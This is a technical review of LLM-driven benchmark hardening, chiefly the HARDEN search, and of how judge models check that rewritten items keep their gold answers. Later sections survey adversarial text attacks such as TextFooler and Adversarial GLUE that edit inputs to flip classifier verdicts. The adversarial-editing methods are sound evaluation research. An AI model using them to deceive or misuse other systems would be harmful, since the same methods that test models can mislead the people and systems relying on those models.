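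Before the search starts, Opus 4.8 reads the sampled items with their gold answers and grading code, then lists kinds of edit that suit the domain, which Kumaran and colleagues call complexity axes. The ten axes for FinQA include shortening row labels to the abbreviations that companies use, adding subtotals or comparative columns beside the needed figure, mixing fiscal and calendar dates, and moving a fact into a footnote. Several alter the cells or sentences that the answer comes from, so they carry the risks of indirection.

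The search ranks the axes at the start of each generation. An axis gets 4I/A + G/A points, where A is the number of times the search has used it, G is the number of resulting variants that passed the checks, and I is the number of those that also lowered the score. An unused axis gets 1.5 points. An axis that Opus 4.8 marked as high priority at the start gets three more, and one that has failed to lower the score in two or more uses loses four. For FinQA, Kumaran and colleagues also added five points for shortening table labels and four for making table look-ups ambiguous. Past success can contribute at most five points, so their own preferences affect the FinQA ranking about as much as the search results do.

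Opus 4.8 then writes eleven variants of the current parent, which is the seed in the first generation. It picks one axis for each variant and prefers axes it has not yet used on that item. Its instructions are to identify every fact the gold answer depends on before editing, and to avoid introducing contradictions or deleting necessary information.

Opus 4.8 then judges each variant in six separate calls, three on whether the gold answer still holds and three on whether the variant is realistic. A variant must pass at least two of the three calls on each question. Ordinary code confirms that the edit changed only the permitted files. The task model then answers each surviving variant ten times.

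Scores from ten responses can only be multiples of 0.1, so ties are common. HARDEN breaks them by semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it. They group responses that mean the same thing, so that "$18" and "eighteen dollars" count as one answer, and compute the entropy over the groups, weighting each response by the probability the model gave it. HARDEN adapts a simpler version from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which only requires counting how often each meaning occurs. For items with three labels, the formula is

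u = −Σ p log p / log 3

where p is the share of the ten responses that give a particular label, and the sum runs over the labels. Dividing by log 3 makes the maximum 1. (For FinQA, the groups are the distinct numerical results and the divisor is log 10.) Suppose the gold answer is "yes" and the model gets two variants right five times out of ten. On one, its other five responses are all "no", which gives an entropy of 0.63. On the other, they are three "no" and two "maybe", which gives 0.94. The second variant ranks higher.

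Each generation keeps the five best candidates from among the new variants and earlier survivors, and the best one becomes the next parent. The other four influence the search only through the record given to Opus 4.8 when it writes more variants. Since each generation builds on the previous winner, edits can accumulate. For example, a FinQA table might first lose its long row labels and then gain a column of similar figures. After four generations, the search returns the best variant if it scores lower than the seed, and otherwise keeps the seed. One item can therefore take 44 variants and 440 responses from the task model, plus the judges' calls.

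In one ContractNLI item, the statement is that the receiving party shall destroy or return some confidential information when the agreement ends, and the gold answer is "not mentioned". HARDEN's variant adds formal recitals at the top of the agreement, in which two companies, CombiChem and DuPont Pharmaceuticals, are discussing a possible transaction and wish to protect what they disclose. It also pads the signature block and adds addresses for notices, but keeps the operative clauses word for word. The largest Qwen model was right in all ten responses to the original and in three of ten to the variant. The recitals don't mention returning or destroying information, so the gold answer still seems correct. It is unclear why the added text misled the model, because Kumaran and colleagues print none of its responses.

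### How far scores fell

The table below shows percent accuracy over all 200 items. The "one rewrite" columns are baselines in which Opus 4.8 tried once to make each item harder. Where a rewrite failed the checks, or HARDEN found no harder version, the results use the original item.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 size | Original | One rewrite | One rewrite with web search | HARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
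| FinQA | 35B | 71.6 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 49.4 |
| FinQA | 122B | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| FinQA | 397B | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
| PubMedQA | 35B | 76.1 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| PubMedQA | 122B | 77.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 33.5 |
| PubMedQA | 397B | 76.8 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 37.9 |
| ContractNLI | 35B | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 53.8 |
| ContractNLI | 122B | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 54.3 |
| ContractNLI | 397B | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 60.0 |

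Averaged over the three models, HARDEN lowered accuracy by 16.1 points on FinQA, 36.3 on PubMedQA and 15.6 on ContractNLI. Kumaran and colleagues write these falls with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Relative to the original scores, the falls are about 22%, 47% and 22%. In the abstract, the average fall of 22.7 points is measured from the original items, whereas the "up to 49.9%" is the gap between HARDEN and the rewrite with web search on PubMedQA. The largest fall from an original score was 44.2 points.

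The search found a lower-scoring variant in 954 of its 1,800 runs, one for each pairing of item and model. On those items, accuracy fell by 25 to 64 points, depending on the benchmark and model. On PubMedQA, the middle-sized model's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what random guessing among three labels would score. The variants may have misled the model, or some of their gold answers may have become wrong, since a search for low scores selects for both.

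Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the method stays effective as models grow, because the average fall was 21.5 points for the smallest model, 25.2 for the middle one and 21.2 for the largest. The average holds steady because of PubMedQA; on the other two benchmarks combined, it shrinks with model size, from about 19 points to 16 and then 12. On FinQA, the search also made about half as many items harder for the largest model as for the smallest (61 versus 126). The method therefore seems less effective on larger models in this family, at least on contracts and financial tables.

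### Why one rewrite does so little

In the baselines, Opus 4.8 was given the item, its gold answer and five difficult items from the same benchmark, and wrote one version meant to be harder. The largest Qwen model had scored lowest on 20 items in a separate pool of 100, and the five came from those 20. The rewrites lowered FinQA scores by 1.4 points on average, or 2.4 with web search, and hardly changed ContractNLI scores. They raised PubMedQA scores by 3.9 points, or 5.6 with web search.

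When Kumaran and colleagues read the rewrites, they found mostly longer or reworded text, with the decisive evidence as easy to find as before. One rewrite expanded "15 degrees head-down tilt" into a fuller description of the same position. Web search made the texts more authentic, with thousands separators in the tables and a more clinical style in the abstracts, but the decisive figures and findings were still easy to find. A model writing a variant also gets no feedback on whether another model will fail it. HARDEN can find the rare edit that works because it tries many and measures the effect of each.

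This doesn't explain why the PubMedQA scores went up. A likely reason is that the mutation model is given the gold answer and has to keep it right, so it may state the evidence for that answer more clearly than the original abstract did. *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) gives an example of this kind of leak. It defines 22 fixed editing operations for multiple-choice questions and applies each one to questions from four subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It doesn't select variants by how models perform on them. One operation, which adds "irrelevant" information to the options, raised average accuracy by 9.4 points. In the paper's example, the question asks how the psychologist Jean Piaget described children, and the edit adds "supported by Piaget's research in 1952" to the right option and "a common misconception" to a wrong one.

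In Wu and Liu's experiments on eight models, the operations lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on average, but rewording the question lowered it by only 1.3. The largest fall, 43.8 points, came from reversing the question, which is hard to count as added difficulty. For example, asking what children are *not*, according to Piaget, makes three of the four options right, and Wu and Liu give 0.3 credit to a response that names only some of them. A model that named only one right option every time would score 30%, so the grading rule may account for much of the fall.

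HARDEN's comparison with single rewrites is also lopsided because the baselines had one attempt per item and the search had up to 44. Kumaran and colleagues did not test writing 44 independent variants and keeping the hardest. Their results show that trying many variants and measuring them works, but not whether it helps to build each generation on the last.

### How much of the fall is luck

A score based on ten responses is noisy, so a search that keeps the lowest of many such scores will tend to select variants that scored low by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on each of 44 variants of an item, the lowest of the 44 measured scores would still average about 37%.

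Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in the opposite case, where models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores higher on a small set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on items not used in the selection. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. Scoring the first and last versions on fresh items removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

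The equivalent for HARDEN would be to collect ten new responses to each seed and to its chosen variant. Kumaran and colleagues describe no such step, so their reported falls probably include some luck. Baselines with one variant per item don't benefit from this luck, which makes the contrast with HARDEN look larger than it is. Still, luck is unlikely to explain most of a 36-point fall, because it can only affect results where a model's answers vary, and the Qwen models mostly gave the same answer each time to an original item. Their average entropy on the originals was between 0.08 and 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1.

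### What the experiments leave open

Kumaran and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, the long working-out that many current models do before answering, after a trial showed no consistent benefit from it. The trial used 15 original items per benchmark, with two responses to each. With reasoning on, the smallest model's score on FinQA fell from 76.7% to 73.3%, and the middle-sized model's score on PubMedQA rose from 46.7% to 50.0%. Each difference is one response out of 30. The trial included no hardened variants, so it doesn't show how well reasoning models would do on them.

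All three task models come from the Qwen family, and one mutation model wrote every variant. The search ran separately for each task model, so each was tested on different variants, and their HARDEN scores cannot show which performs better on difficult documents. To compare models, developers would have to test them all on one fixed set of variants. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure whether variants that one model fails are also hard for another, and they did not release the variants or the code.

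*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) includes a test of this sort of transfer. Its developers kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions about Taiwan that at least one of seven models had got wrong. To check whether these questions were unfairly hard for those seven, they repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh on the result. Left-out models of middling strength scored within 3% of the average of the other six, and the ranking of the models didn't change. Such a test would be harder for HARDEN to pass, because a search that rewrites one item dozens of times against one model has far more chances to fit that model's quirks than a selection among finished questions.

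### Choosing variants with several models

Using several models to select variants can make difficulty less dependent on any one model. In *ARENABENCHER*, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) rank variants by their average loss, a measure of how badly a model does on an item, over a random sample of models. For each item, they drew three models from a pool of six small open ones, using each model about equally often. In each of three rounds, GPT-4o wrote five candidates and checked them, and the three hardest then served as examples in the next prompt. GPT-4o wrote each question and its answer together, so the gold answer could change.

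On GSM8K, average accuracy in the pool fell by 33.2 points when three models guided the selection and by 24.4 points when one did. Each of the six models lost more under the three-model rule. This suggests the variants exploit weaknesses the models share, but all six belonged to the pool, so the result can't show how a model outside it would perform.

The variants were not better at telling the models apart. Liu and colleagues measure "separability" as the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and "fairness" as how evenly failures are spread across the models. By their formulas the two always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other. On GSM8K, fairness rose from 84.8% to 87.8% and separability fell from 15.2% to 12.2%. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the new GSM8K items and judged that 96 were correct and 95 tested the same skill as the original. In one faulty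 item that GPT-4o's check had missed, the rewrite had dropped a time limit needed to compare speeds and distances, so the question had no answer.

The search in *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a benchmark for a wide gap between the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 and for a low average of the two. It revises the program that generates the items rather than editing one item at a time. The program writes new tasks with new code to check the answers, so this method, too, does not keep the original gold answers.

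Five rounds of this search, starting from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, produced problems that were also hard for models not used in the search. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 90% to 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 83% to 14%. When Chen and colleagues ran the search without any feedback from models, the new problems were easier than the originals, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved all of them. That fits the result for HARDEN's single rewrites on PubMedQA. The gap between the two models that guided the search widened from 25 to 55 points on a set of programming problems but narrowed from 67 to 53 on the mathematics problems.

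These experiments also suggest that some of HARDEN's difficulty, which was measured with reasoning turned off, could disappear once a model reasons before answering. On the programming problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 74% to 40% without reasoning, but only from 79% to 77% with it. On the mathematics problems, it lost more than half its score either way. These tasks are so different from HARDEN's that they are a weak guide to how much difficulty would disappear. Faulty tasks may also have contributed to the falls that Chen and colleagues report. Claude Opus 5, which they used to judge quality, rated only 70% of the final tasks as meeting all their criteria, including being well-formed and having a reliable grader.

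### Harder at the same skill

In one of Chen and colleagues' programming examples, the seed item is a routine exercise. Given a list of non-zero numbers, the solver must construct a second list so that the products of matching entries add up to zero. After several rounds of changes, the solver must instead read a faulty checking program and find an input for which it gives the wrong result. The item now tests code auditing, which the seed item did not.

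*Make Benchmarks Live Again* (ICML 2026) objects to this kind of drift, arguing that simply making tasks harder can shift a test towards abilities it was never meant to measure. This undermines its construct validity (the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to). The paper's proposed method, SEB, keeps the seed benchmark's domain and list of skills fixed and looks for recurring patterns in how current models perform. These include failures and biases, as well as shortcuts and fragile reasoning that a correct final answer can hide. Several cooperating agents then combine the patterns they have confirmed with new formulations of the same skills. SEB produced versions of AIME 2025 and HumanEval (a set of short programming tasks) on which the top scores were less bunched and weak, medium and leading models were easier to tell apart.

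HARDEN keeps the question and answer fixed, which makes drift in what an item tests less likely but doesn't rule it out. Once a FinQA table has abbreviated labels and several similar columns, the item tests reading crowded tables at least as much as arithmetic. A company that works with such tables would arguably want this shift.

Minimising the score has another drawback, since items that nearly every model fails separate the models no better than items that nearly every model solves. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes BenchFill, a method that finds difficulty levels at which a benchmark has too few items and modifies existing items to reach them. The experiments covered 24 such gaps, three in each of eight benchmarks. GPT-5.4 checked the reference answers, and human experts audited the final items. When the target is a chosen difficulty level, a variant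 that the task model solves half the time could be more useful than one that it solves once in ten tries, but HARDEN always ranks the second one higher.

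## How a language model checks that the answer still holds

Only the equivalence check stops HARDEN's search from keeping variants whose gold answer is no longer correct. Equivalence checks differ mainly in what the judge model is given to read. A judge given the seed item can see what has changed, but may read the variant as if it still meant the same thing as the seed. A judge given the gold answer can verify it instead of solving the item, but may accept an answer it would not have reached by itself. A judge given neither has to solve the item.

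| Design | What the judge reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity or entailment model | Seed and variant | How close the texts are, or whether each follows from the other |
| Direct comparison | Seed and variant | Whether they mean the same |
| Extraction and audit (HARDEN) | A list of needed facts, and the variant | Whether every listed fact is still there |
| Double check | Variant and one proposed answer at a time | Whether that answer is right |
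| Blind re-solving | Variant only | What the answer is |
| Certification by dimension | Original and rewrite | Whether each named aspect of the meaning is unchanged |

### Similarity scores and entailment models

The older automatic checks use an embedding model instead of prompting a language model. The embedding model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the check passes a variant if the angle between its vector and the seed's is small enough. Texts on the same topic in similar words get similar vectors even when one denies what the other affirms. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, give the example of a patient who "has chest pain" and one who "denies chest pain".

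Alkaeed and colleagues tested whether 16 models would answer medical exam questions the same way after a rewording, so the rewordings had to keep the clinical meaning. GPT-4o mini wrote ten for each of 200 questions. The researchers filtered these with three entailment models, which are smaller networks trained to classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A rewording passed a model if the probability of entailment was at least 0.85 in both directions and the probability of contradiction was low in both. They kept the 1,776 of 2,000 rewordings that passed at least two of the three models.

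The 0.85 threshold came from trying several values and comparing the results with the verdicts of two LLM judges. The same judges then reviewed the rewordings that passed, so their approval is weaker support for the filter than it looks.

Entailment in both directions is a test of semantic equivalence. It suits paraphrase, but it would reject every variant with a distractor, since a story about Janet's ducks doesn't entail that she also keeps cows. We could instead require only that the variant entail the seed. The version with cows and the saving clause that Janet keeps the rest of the milk and sells only the eggs would then pass. This test is nearly right for monotone tasks, but it fails for a contract item labelled "not mentioned", because a contract with an extra clause still entails everything in the original, even if that clause settles the question.

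### Asking whether two texts mean the same

A prompted language model can compare the two texts directly. Alkaeed and colleagues gave the 1,776 surviving pairs of original and reworded questions to GPT-5.2 and to MedLLaMA3, a model adapted to medicine. Each model received the questions without the answer options or the gold answer, and had to answer yes or no to whether the rewording preserved the exact clinical meaning, intent and level of detail. The required answer was no, with a short reason, if there was any change in the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, recorded findings or overall context, which included severity, timing, side of the body, numbers, negation and degree of certainty. The two models rejected 23 pairs between them, and a clinician who reviewed those restored eight.

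This design has an advantage on difficult items because the judge can notice that "left" has become "right" without being able to diagnose the patient. But the judge is still checking whether the meaning has stayed the same.

A judge that strictly followed an arithmetic version of this prompt would reject the duck problem with cows, even with the saving clause. The developer could instead ask only whether the same answer still holds. The version with the clause should then pass, but the version without it may pass too, because the judge has just read a seed in which "the remainder" can only mean eggs and may read the variant the same way. A task model never sees the seed, so it has no such hint that the milk is not for sale.

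### HARDEN's list of needed facts

HARDEN splits the comparison into two steps and uses Claude Opus 4.8, which also writes the variants, for both. In the extraction step, the model receives the parent item with its gold answer and lists the smallest set of facts in the input that the answer depends on. In the audit step, it checks whether a variant still contains every fact on that list. Kumaran and colleagues print both prompts.

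Each entry on the list has a label, the value found in the input, criteria for acceptable values, and a reason, which must quote the words of the gold answer that would become wrong if the fact changed. In one of the prompt's examples, a 63-year-old qualifies for a programme open to people under 65. Any age up to 64 is acceptable, so a variant with a 64-year-old passes and one with a 66-year-old fails. (The example is slightly inconsistent, because the expected output includes the words "Age 63", which would be false of the 64-year-old.) The model also records how facts combine, such as whether the answer needs both of two conditions or only one.

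The list always includes the task itself: the quantity requested, the operation, the direction of any comparison, the period, the units and the form of the answer. A variant therefore fails if it replaces the seed's percentage change with a ratio, even if all the figures are intact.

The auditor marks each entry as preserved or missing, and the variant passes only if nothing is missing and the relationships still hold. The auditor must mark a fact as missing when in doubt, because the prompt ranks a false acceptance as the worse error. It doesn't receive the parent text or a separate field with the gold answer, although the quotations in the list usually reveal the answer. The three audits of each variant run at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness.

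For the duck problem, a good list would contain the 16 eggs, the three eaten, the four used for muffins, the price of $2 an egg, the sale of the rest, and the request for daily earnings in dollars. The recorded relationship would be (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. The version with cows and the saving clause contains all of these, so it passes. This check works better here than a strict comparison of meaning because it doesn't count added facts against a variant.

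The version without the clause also contains all of it. The eggs, the price and the sale of "the remainder" are still there, and the question is word for word the same. An auditor that follows the prompt will pass it. The auditor could catch the fault if the list specified that the remainder consists only of eggs. But the extraction step uses only the parent, where the remainder can't be anything else, so there is little reason to include that detail.

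### What the audit does not look for

The duck problem shows a general gap in the audit prompt: every instruction concerns facts that may be missing or changed, and none requires the judge to examine what the variant adds. The closest check is whether the gold answer would still be accurate with the variant's value for a listed fact, but an addition can leave that value unchanged and still supply a competing one.

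Edits to a financial table can easily make a second answer defensible. Suppose a question asks for the change in net revenue, and the table has a row called "net revenue" with 5,735 for one year and 5,829 for the next. The gold answer is 94. A rewrite adds a row called "net revenue, as adjusted", with 5,702 and 5,861, and changes the original label to "revenue, net". The question, the original figures and the meaning of their label are unchanged, but a reader could now defend 159 as well as 94. Kumaran and colleagues gave extra points for both kinds of edit, adding a similar row and rewording a label.

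The gap is wider when the answer is "not mentioned". That label depends on something being absent from the contract, and the extraction prompt gives the model almost no way to record an absence. The model must take every value from the input, never enter an empty value, and leave out any item it can't find a value for. For the statement that the receiving party shall destroy or return some confidential information, a list made by these rules might contain little more than the statement and the task of classifying it. If a rewrite added a clause requiring the return of all documents, every listed item would still be there, even though the right answer would have changed.

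The check probably works better in practice than its wording suggests. Opus 4.8 may notice a glaring new clause without being told to look for one, and a model that doesn't follow the extraction prompt literally could list "no clause on return or destruction" as a fact. The mutation model is also instructed not to introduce contradictions. But these safeguards are informal, and Kumaran and colleagues compared the correctness check with human judgement only on FinQA and PubMedQA, so its reliability on contracts is unknown. A simple addition would be for the auditor to judge whether each new or altered sentence could support a different answer.

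The search adds another weakness, because the extraction prompt takes the parent as its input, and after the first generation the parent is itself a variant. If a faulty variant passes the check and becomes the parent, the model extracts the next list from the faulty text and a gold answer that it has to justify. All later variants are then checked against a list that includes the error. Extracting the list once, from the seed, would prevent this.

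### Accepting the gold answer and rejecting a planted one

Wang and colleagues built their check around the answer instead of the seed, and they use GPT-4 for every role. Before any rewriting, GPT-4 tries to solve each seed without seeing the gold answer, and the pipeline drops the ones it gets wrong, which were 35 of 400. The reasoning is that a model can't be trusted to verify answers to problems it can't solve, but this filter also removes the seeds that were hardest for GPT-4.

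After writing a variant, GPT-4 also writes a wrong answer to it by altering the gold answer. In two separate calls, the verifier reads the variant with one of the two answers, writes one line of reasoning, and replies yes or no. The variant is kept only if the verifier accepts the gold answer and rejects the wrong one. The verifier's prompt contains two worked examples, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect one, to discourage it from always giving the same verdict.

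The planted answer guards against a judge that approves too easily. A judge that says yes 95% of the time, whatever it reads, would pass 95% of variants if asked a single question. Asking both questions would cut that to under 5%, because the judge would also have to say no to the planted answer.

The double check discarded about 24% of the instances, mostly edits for which GPT-4 had to supply a new answer. It discarded 35% of the variants with altered key details and 29% of those with more complex questions, but only about 9% each of paraphrases and variants with added noise. It discarded six of the 96 GSM8K variants with added noise, the kind of edit that produced Janet's cows. These rates don't show how many of the discarded variants were faulty.

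An ambiguous variant can still pass this check. If the cow problem lacked the saving clause, the planted answer might be $20. The verifier would accept $18, reject $20 and pass the item. The ambiguity would be exposed only if the planted answer came from the other reading, in which the problem gives no price for the milk. A model that produces wrong answers by altering the right one is unlikely to generate that answer.

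### Anchoring on the gold answer

A judge that sees a proposed answer may look for a calculation that produces it and stop when it finds one. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of a number a person has already seen. In the cow problem, a judge given "18" can subtract seven eggs from 16, double the result, and accept the answer without checking what else Janet sells.

A gap in Wang and colleagues' results is consistent with this. They retained only seeds that GPT-4 had solved, but GPT-4 solved only 93% of the GSM8K variants when tested on them. As a verifier, it had approved answers to the other 7% that it did not reach as a solver. Wang and colleagues explain that GPT-4 had the original problem and its answer when it wrote the variants. That may fully explain the gap, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But some of the 7% could be variants with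 wrong answers that GPT-4 approved because it was shown them, and the scores don't distinguish these from correct variants that it failed to solve.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, ran both kinds of check on the same items from MedCalc-Bench. In this benchmark, a model reads a patient's notes and computes a medical score, such as one for the severity of pneumonia. GPT-4 had extracted the facts behind the gold answers, and scripts had done the arithmetic. Nobody had rewritten the items, but the checks served the same purpose as they would for rewritten ones, which was to test whether the gold answer was right for the text.

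In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the notes, the question, the gold answer and a record of how the benchmark's makers had derived that answer. It could also search the web for scoring rules. It ran five times on each of the 1,047 test items, and an item counted as a likely error if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful fault. This flagged 279 items, or 26.6%.

In the second phase, the same model worked blind, reading only the notes and the question, with access to web search and a program for arithmetic. If the notes lacked a needed value, or the question didn't fit the patient, it was to answer "N/A". The model again ran five times independently, and an answer stood if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another was very close. This produced an answer for 887 items. The answer differed from the gold answer by more than 5% on 220 items and was "N/A" on another 66. Together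 these make up 27.3% of the test set.

Ye and colleagues take the closeness of 26.6% and 27.3% as a sign that the findings are robust. The comparison is too loose, however, to suggest that seeing the gold answer did little harm. The blind phase reached no verdict on 160 items, and the rate was 32% among the 887 it settled. The auditors in the first phase were also told to be conservative. In addition, two similar totals can come from different sets of items.

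### Re-solving the duck problem blind

A developer can use this design on rewritten items by giving the judge only the variant, collecting several answers and comparing them with the gold answer. If the variant includes the saving clause, a competent model should answer 18 every time, and the variant passes.

Without the clause, the outcome depends on the procedure. Since the only price is for eggs, most runs will probably still say 18. If one of five runs objects that the milk has no price, a rule that needs four matching answers passes the variant anyway and discards the useful evidence, which is the objection. A developer who wants to find ambiguous items should look at every dissent and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer, because a judge that has to give a number cannot report that a price is missing.

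Blind re-solving can miss faulty variants when the gold answer is "not mentioned". If a judge skims a long contract and overlooks a new clause that addresses the question, it will still answer "not mentioned", and the faulty variant will pass. A match is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, as with a calculated figure, than when a careless reader would give the same label as a careful one.

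### When the item is too hard for the judge

If the judge's answer differs from the gold answer, one of the two is wrong. The judge's answer is rarely the wrong one on easy items, but it often will be on items that a search has selected for difficulty. The table shows what happens to a sound variant under a rule that requires four matching answers out of five, assuming the five runs are independent.

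| Chance that the judge solves the variant in one run | Chance that the variant passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 92% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 3% |

The check is thus more likely to reject a sound variant the harder it is, which works against the search for harder items. A judge much stronger than the task model helps, and Opus 4.8 probably is much stronger than the Qwen models in HARDEN's experiments. But no such judge exists for a benchmark meant to challenge the strongest models. Wang and colleagues' filter doesn't solve the problem either, because it shows only that the judge can solve the seed, and the variant is meant to be harder.

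Real runs aren't independent. Ye and colleagues warn that their five runs share a model and a prompt, so all five can misread a scoring rule in the same way. Voting removes random errors but not shared ones. If a distractor misleads the judge on every run, the vote is unanimous and wrong. A developer who keeps the gold answer fixed then loses a good variant, while one who adopts the judge's answer, as a relabelling project does, replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Ye and colleagues set aside the 160 items on which the runs disagreed. Physicians then recomputed 50 of the most disputed remaining items and sided with the new answer in 37.

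A judge model can still struggle with harder problems when it is shown the answer. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the correctness of the recorded answers in MATH, a set of competition problems. They assumed that all the recorded answers were correct. The ratings were lower for harder problems, longer problems, and problems on which the judge wrote a longer analysis. The correlations were weak, at most about 0.11 in size, and the effects of difficulty and problem length disappeared after the researchers controlled for the length of the analysis. They explain this by saying that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to go wrong. If the harder problems in MATH also have more faulty recorded answers, some of the lower ratings were justified.

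BenchMaker, a system by Yuan and colleagues for generating new benchmarks, includes a step for resolving conflicts between answers. The generating model solves each of its own questions several times without access to the recorded answer and takes the majority result. If that differs from the recorded answer, the model compares the reasoning behind the two and keeps the answer with the better reasoning. Yuan and colleagues chose this method because earlier research had found models more accurate at comparing two responses than at judging one alone. In a test on mathematics, the step raised their score for correct answers from 0.93 to 0.99, on a scale where the human-written benchmark gets 1. The tested models' error rate on the hardest questions fell from 48% to 43%, probably because some correct answers had been marked wrong when the recorded answer was itself wrong.

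For a rewritten item, the same step could compare the seed's solution with the judge's. This should keep some sound variants that blind re-solving would discard, because a judge that was misled by a distractor may pick the better argument when it sees both. The step works less well for ambiguous variants, because the judge has to choose between solutions such as "nine eggs at $2 each" and "the price of the milk is missing" when the item should be discarded.

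### Certifying one dimension of meaning at a time

The question "Does this mean the same?" is vague enough that a judge can say yes on a general impression. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) breaks it into parts. The paper studies models that read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then rule the conduct safe or unsafe. It tests whether rewording the policy changes the verdict, which required checking that the rewrites set the same rules.

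Three people compared each of 500 rewrites with the original on six dimensions:

- force, such as "must not" as against "should avoid";
- scope, meaning the conduct that the policy covers;
- the set of exceptions;
- the burden of proof;
- the default decision when the evidence doesn't settle the case;
- the level of risk that counts as a violation.

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt, and a model rewrote the others until they passed. A far cruder automatic check confirmed that the rewrite had a suitable length, differed from the original and contained the words needed for a verdict. These tests would not reveal a change in the rules.

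Each pair needed 18 favourable ratings to pass, so if annotators wrongly objected in just 1% of ratings, about one sound rewrite in six would fail. A failure rate of 3% means objections were very rare, which is plausible for light edits such as replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from". Untidy contracts and financial tables would produce many more objections.

A language model could fill in the same kind of form. For word problems, the dimensions might include the quantities, who owns what, the period, the units, and what each "it" or "the remainder" refers to. The last of these would point the judge to the fault in the cow problem, which the other designs can easily miss. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right dimensions. Moving an exception to the front of a policy preserves all six of Weng and colleagues' dimensions, but they acknowledge that it may change which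 obligation stands out to a reader.

That edit also had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models the researchers tested as safety judges. It changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed no such excess. Equivalence checks are a different task, but they also require a model to apply long written instructions, and HARDEN's audit prompt is several pages long. With a small or cheap judge, it would be sensible to repeat the check under a few certified rewordings of the instructions and have a person review any variant whose verdict changes with the wording.

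## How often the checks are wrong

Measuring how often an equivalence check is wrong requires more reliable verdicts for comparison, usually from people. Researchers had people review automatically altered texts well before language models could act as judges. The researchers found that many alterations had changed the right answer, and that the reviewers also made many mistakes.

### Changed labels in older automatic edits

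In the late 2010s, researchers tested text classifiers with programs that replaced words with near-synonyms until the classifier changed its verdict. Many of these programs relied on similarity scores to preserve the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's verdict went from positive to negative. The change counted as a successful attack, although most human readers would probably change their verdict too.

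Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that edits preserved a text's meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, where 4 means "agree". Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues think this wording is misleading, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, which reduced its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the original success had depended on edits that people would not accept, although the stricter settings probably excluded some sound edits too.

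In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 methods of this general kind to five language tasks. They write in their abstract that around 90% of the examples from most methods changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their breakdown doesn't support this. They first dropped examples that fooled one model but not two others, then dropped those with more than 15% of the words changed. Only the remaining examples went to human reviewers, five for each. An example stayed in the benchmark if at least four reviewers chose the original label. The table shows the average percentage removed at each stage for the five methods that alter single words.

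| Task | Did not fool the other models | Too many words changed | Reviewers disagreed | Label changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Entailment, many genres (MNLI) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Entailment, news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Does a sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
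| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

More than three quarters of the examples were removed before any person saw them, most because they had failed as attacks. Depending on the task, reviewers found a changed label in 18% to 31% of the examples they saw and could not agree on another 32% to 52%. The changed labels they found made up only 3% to 6% of all examples, including those removed earlier.

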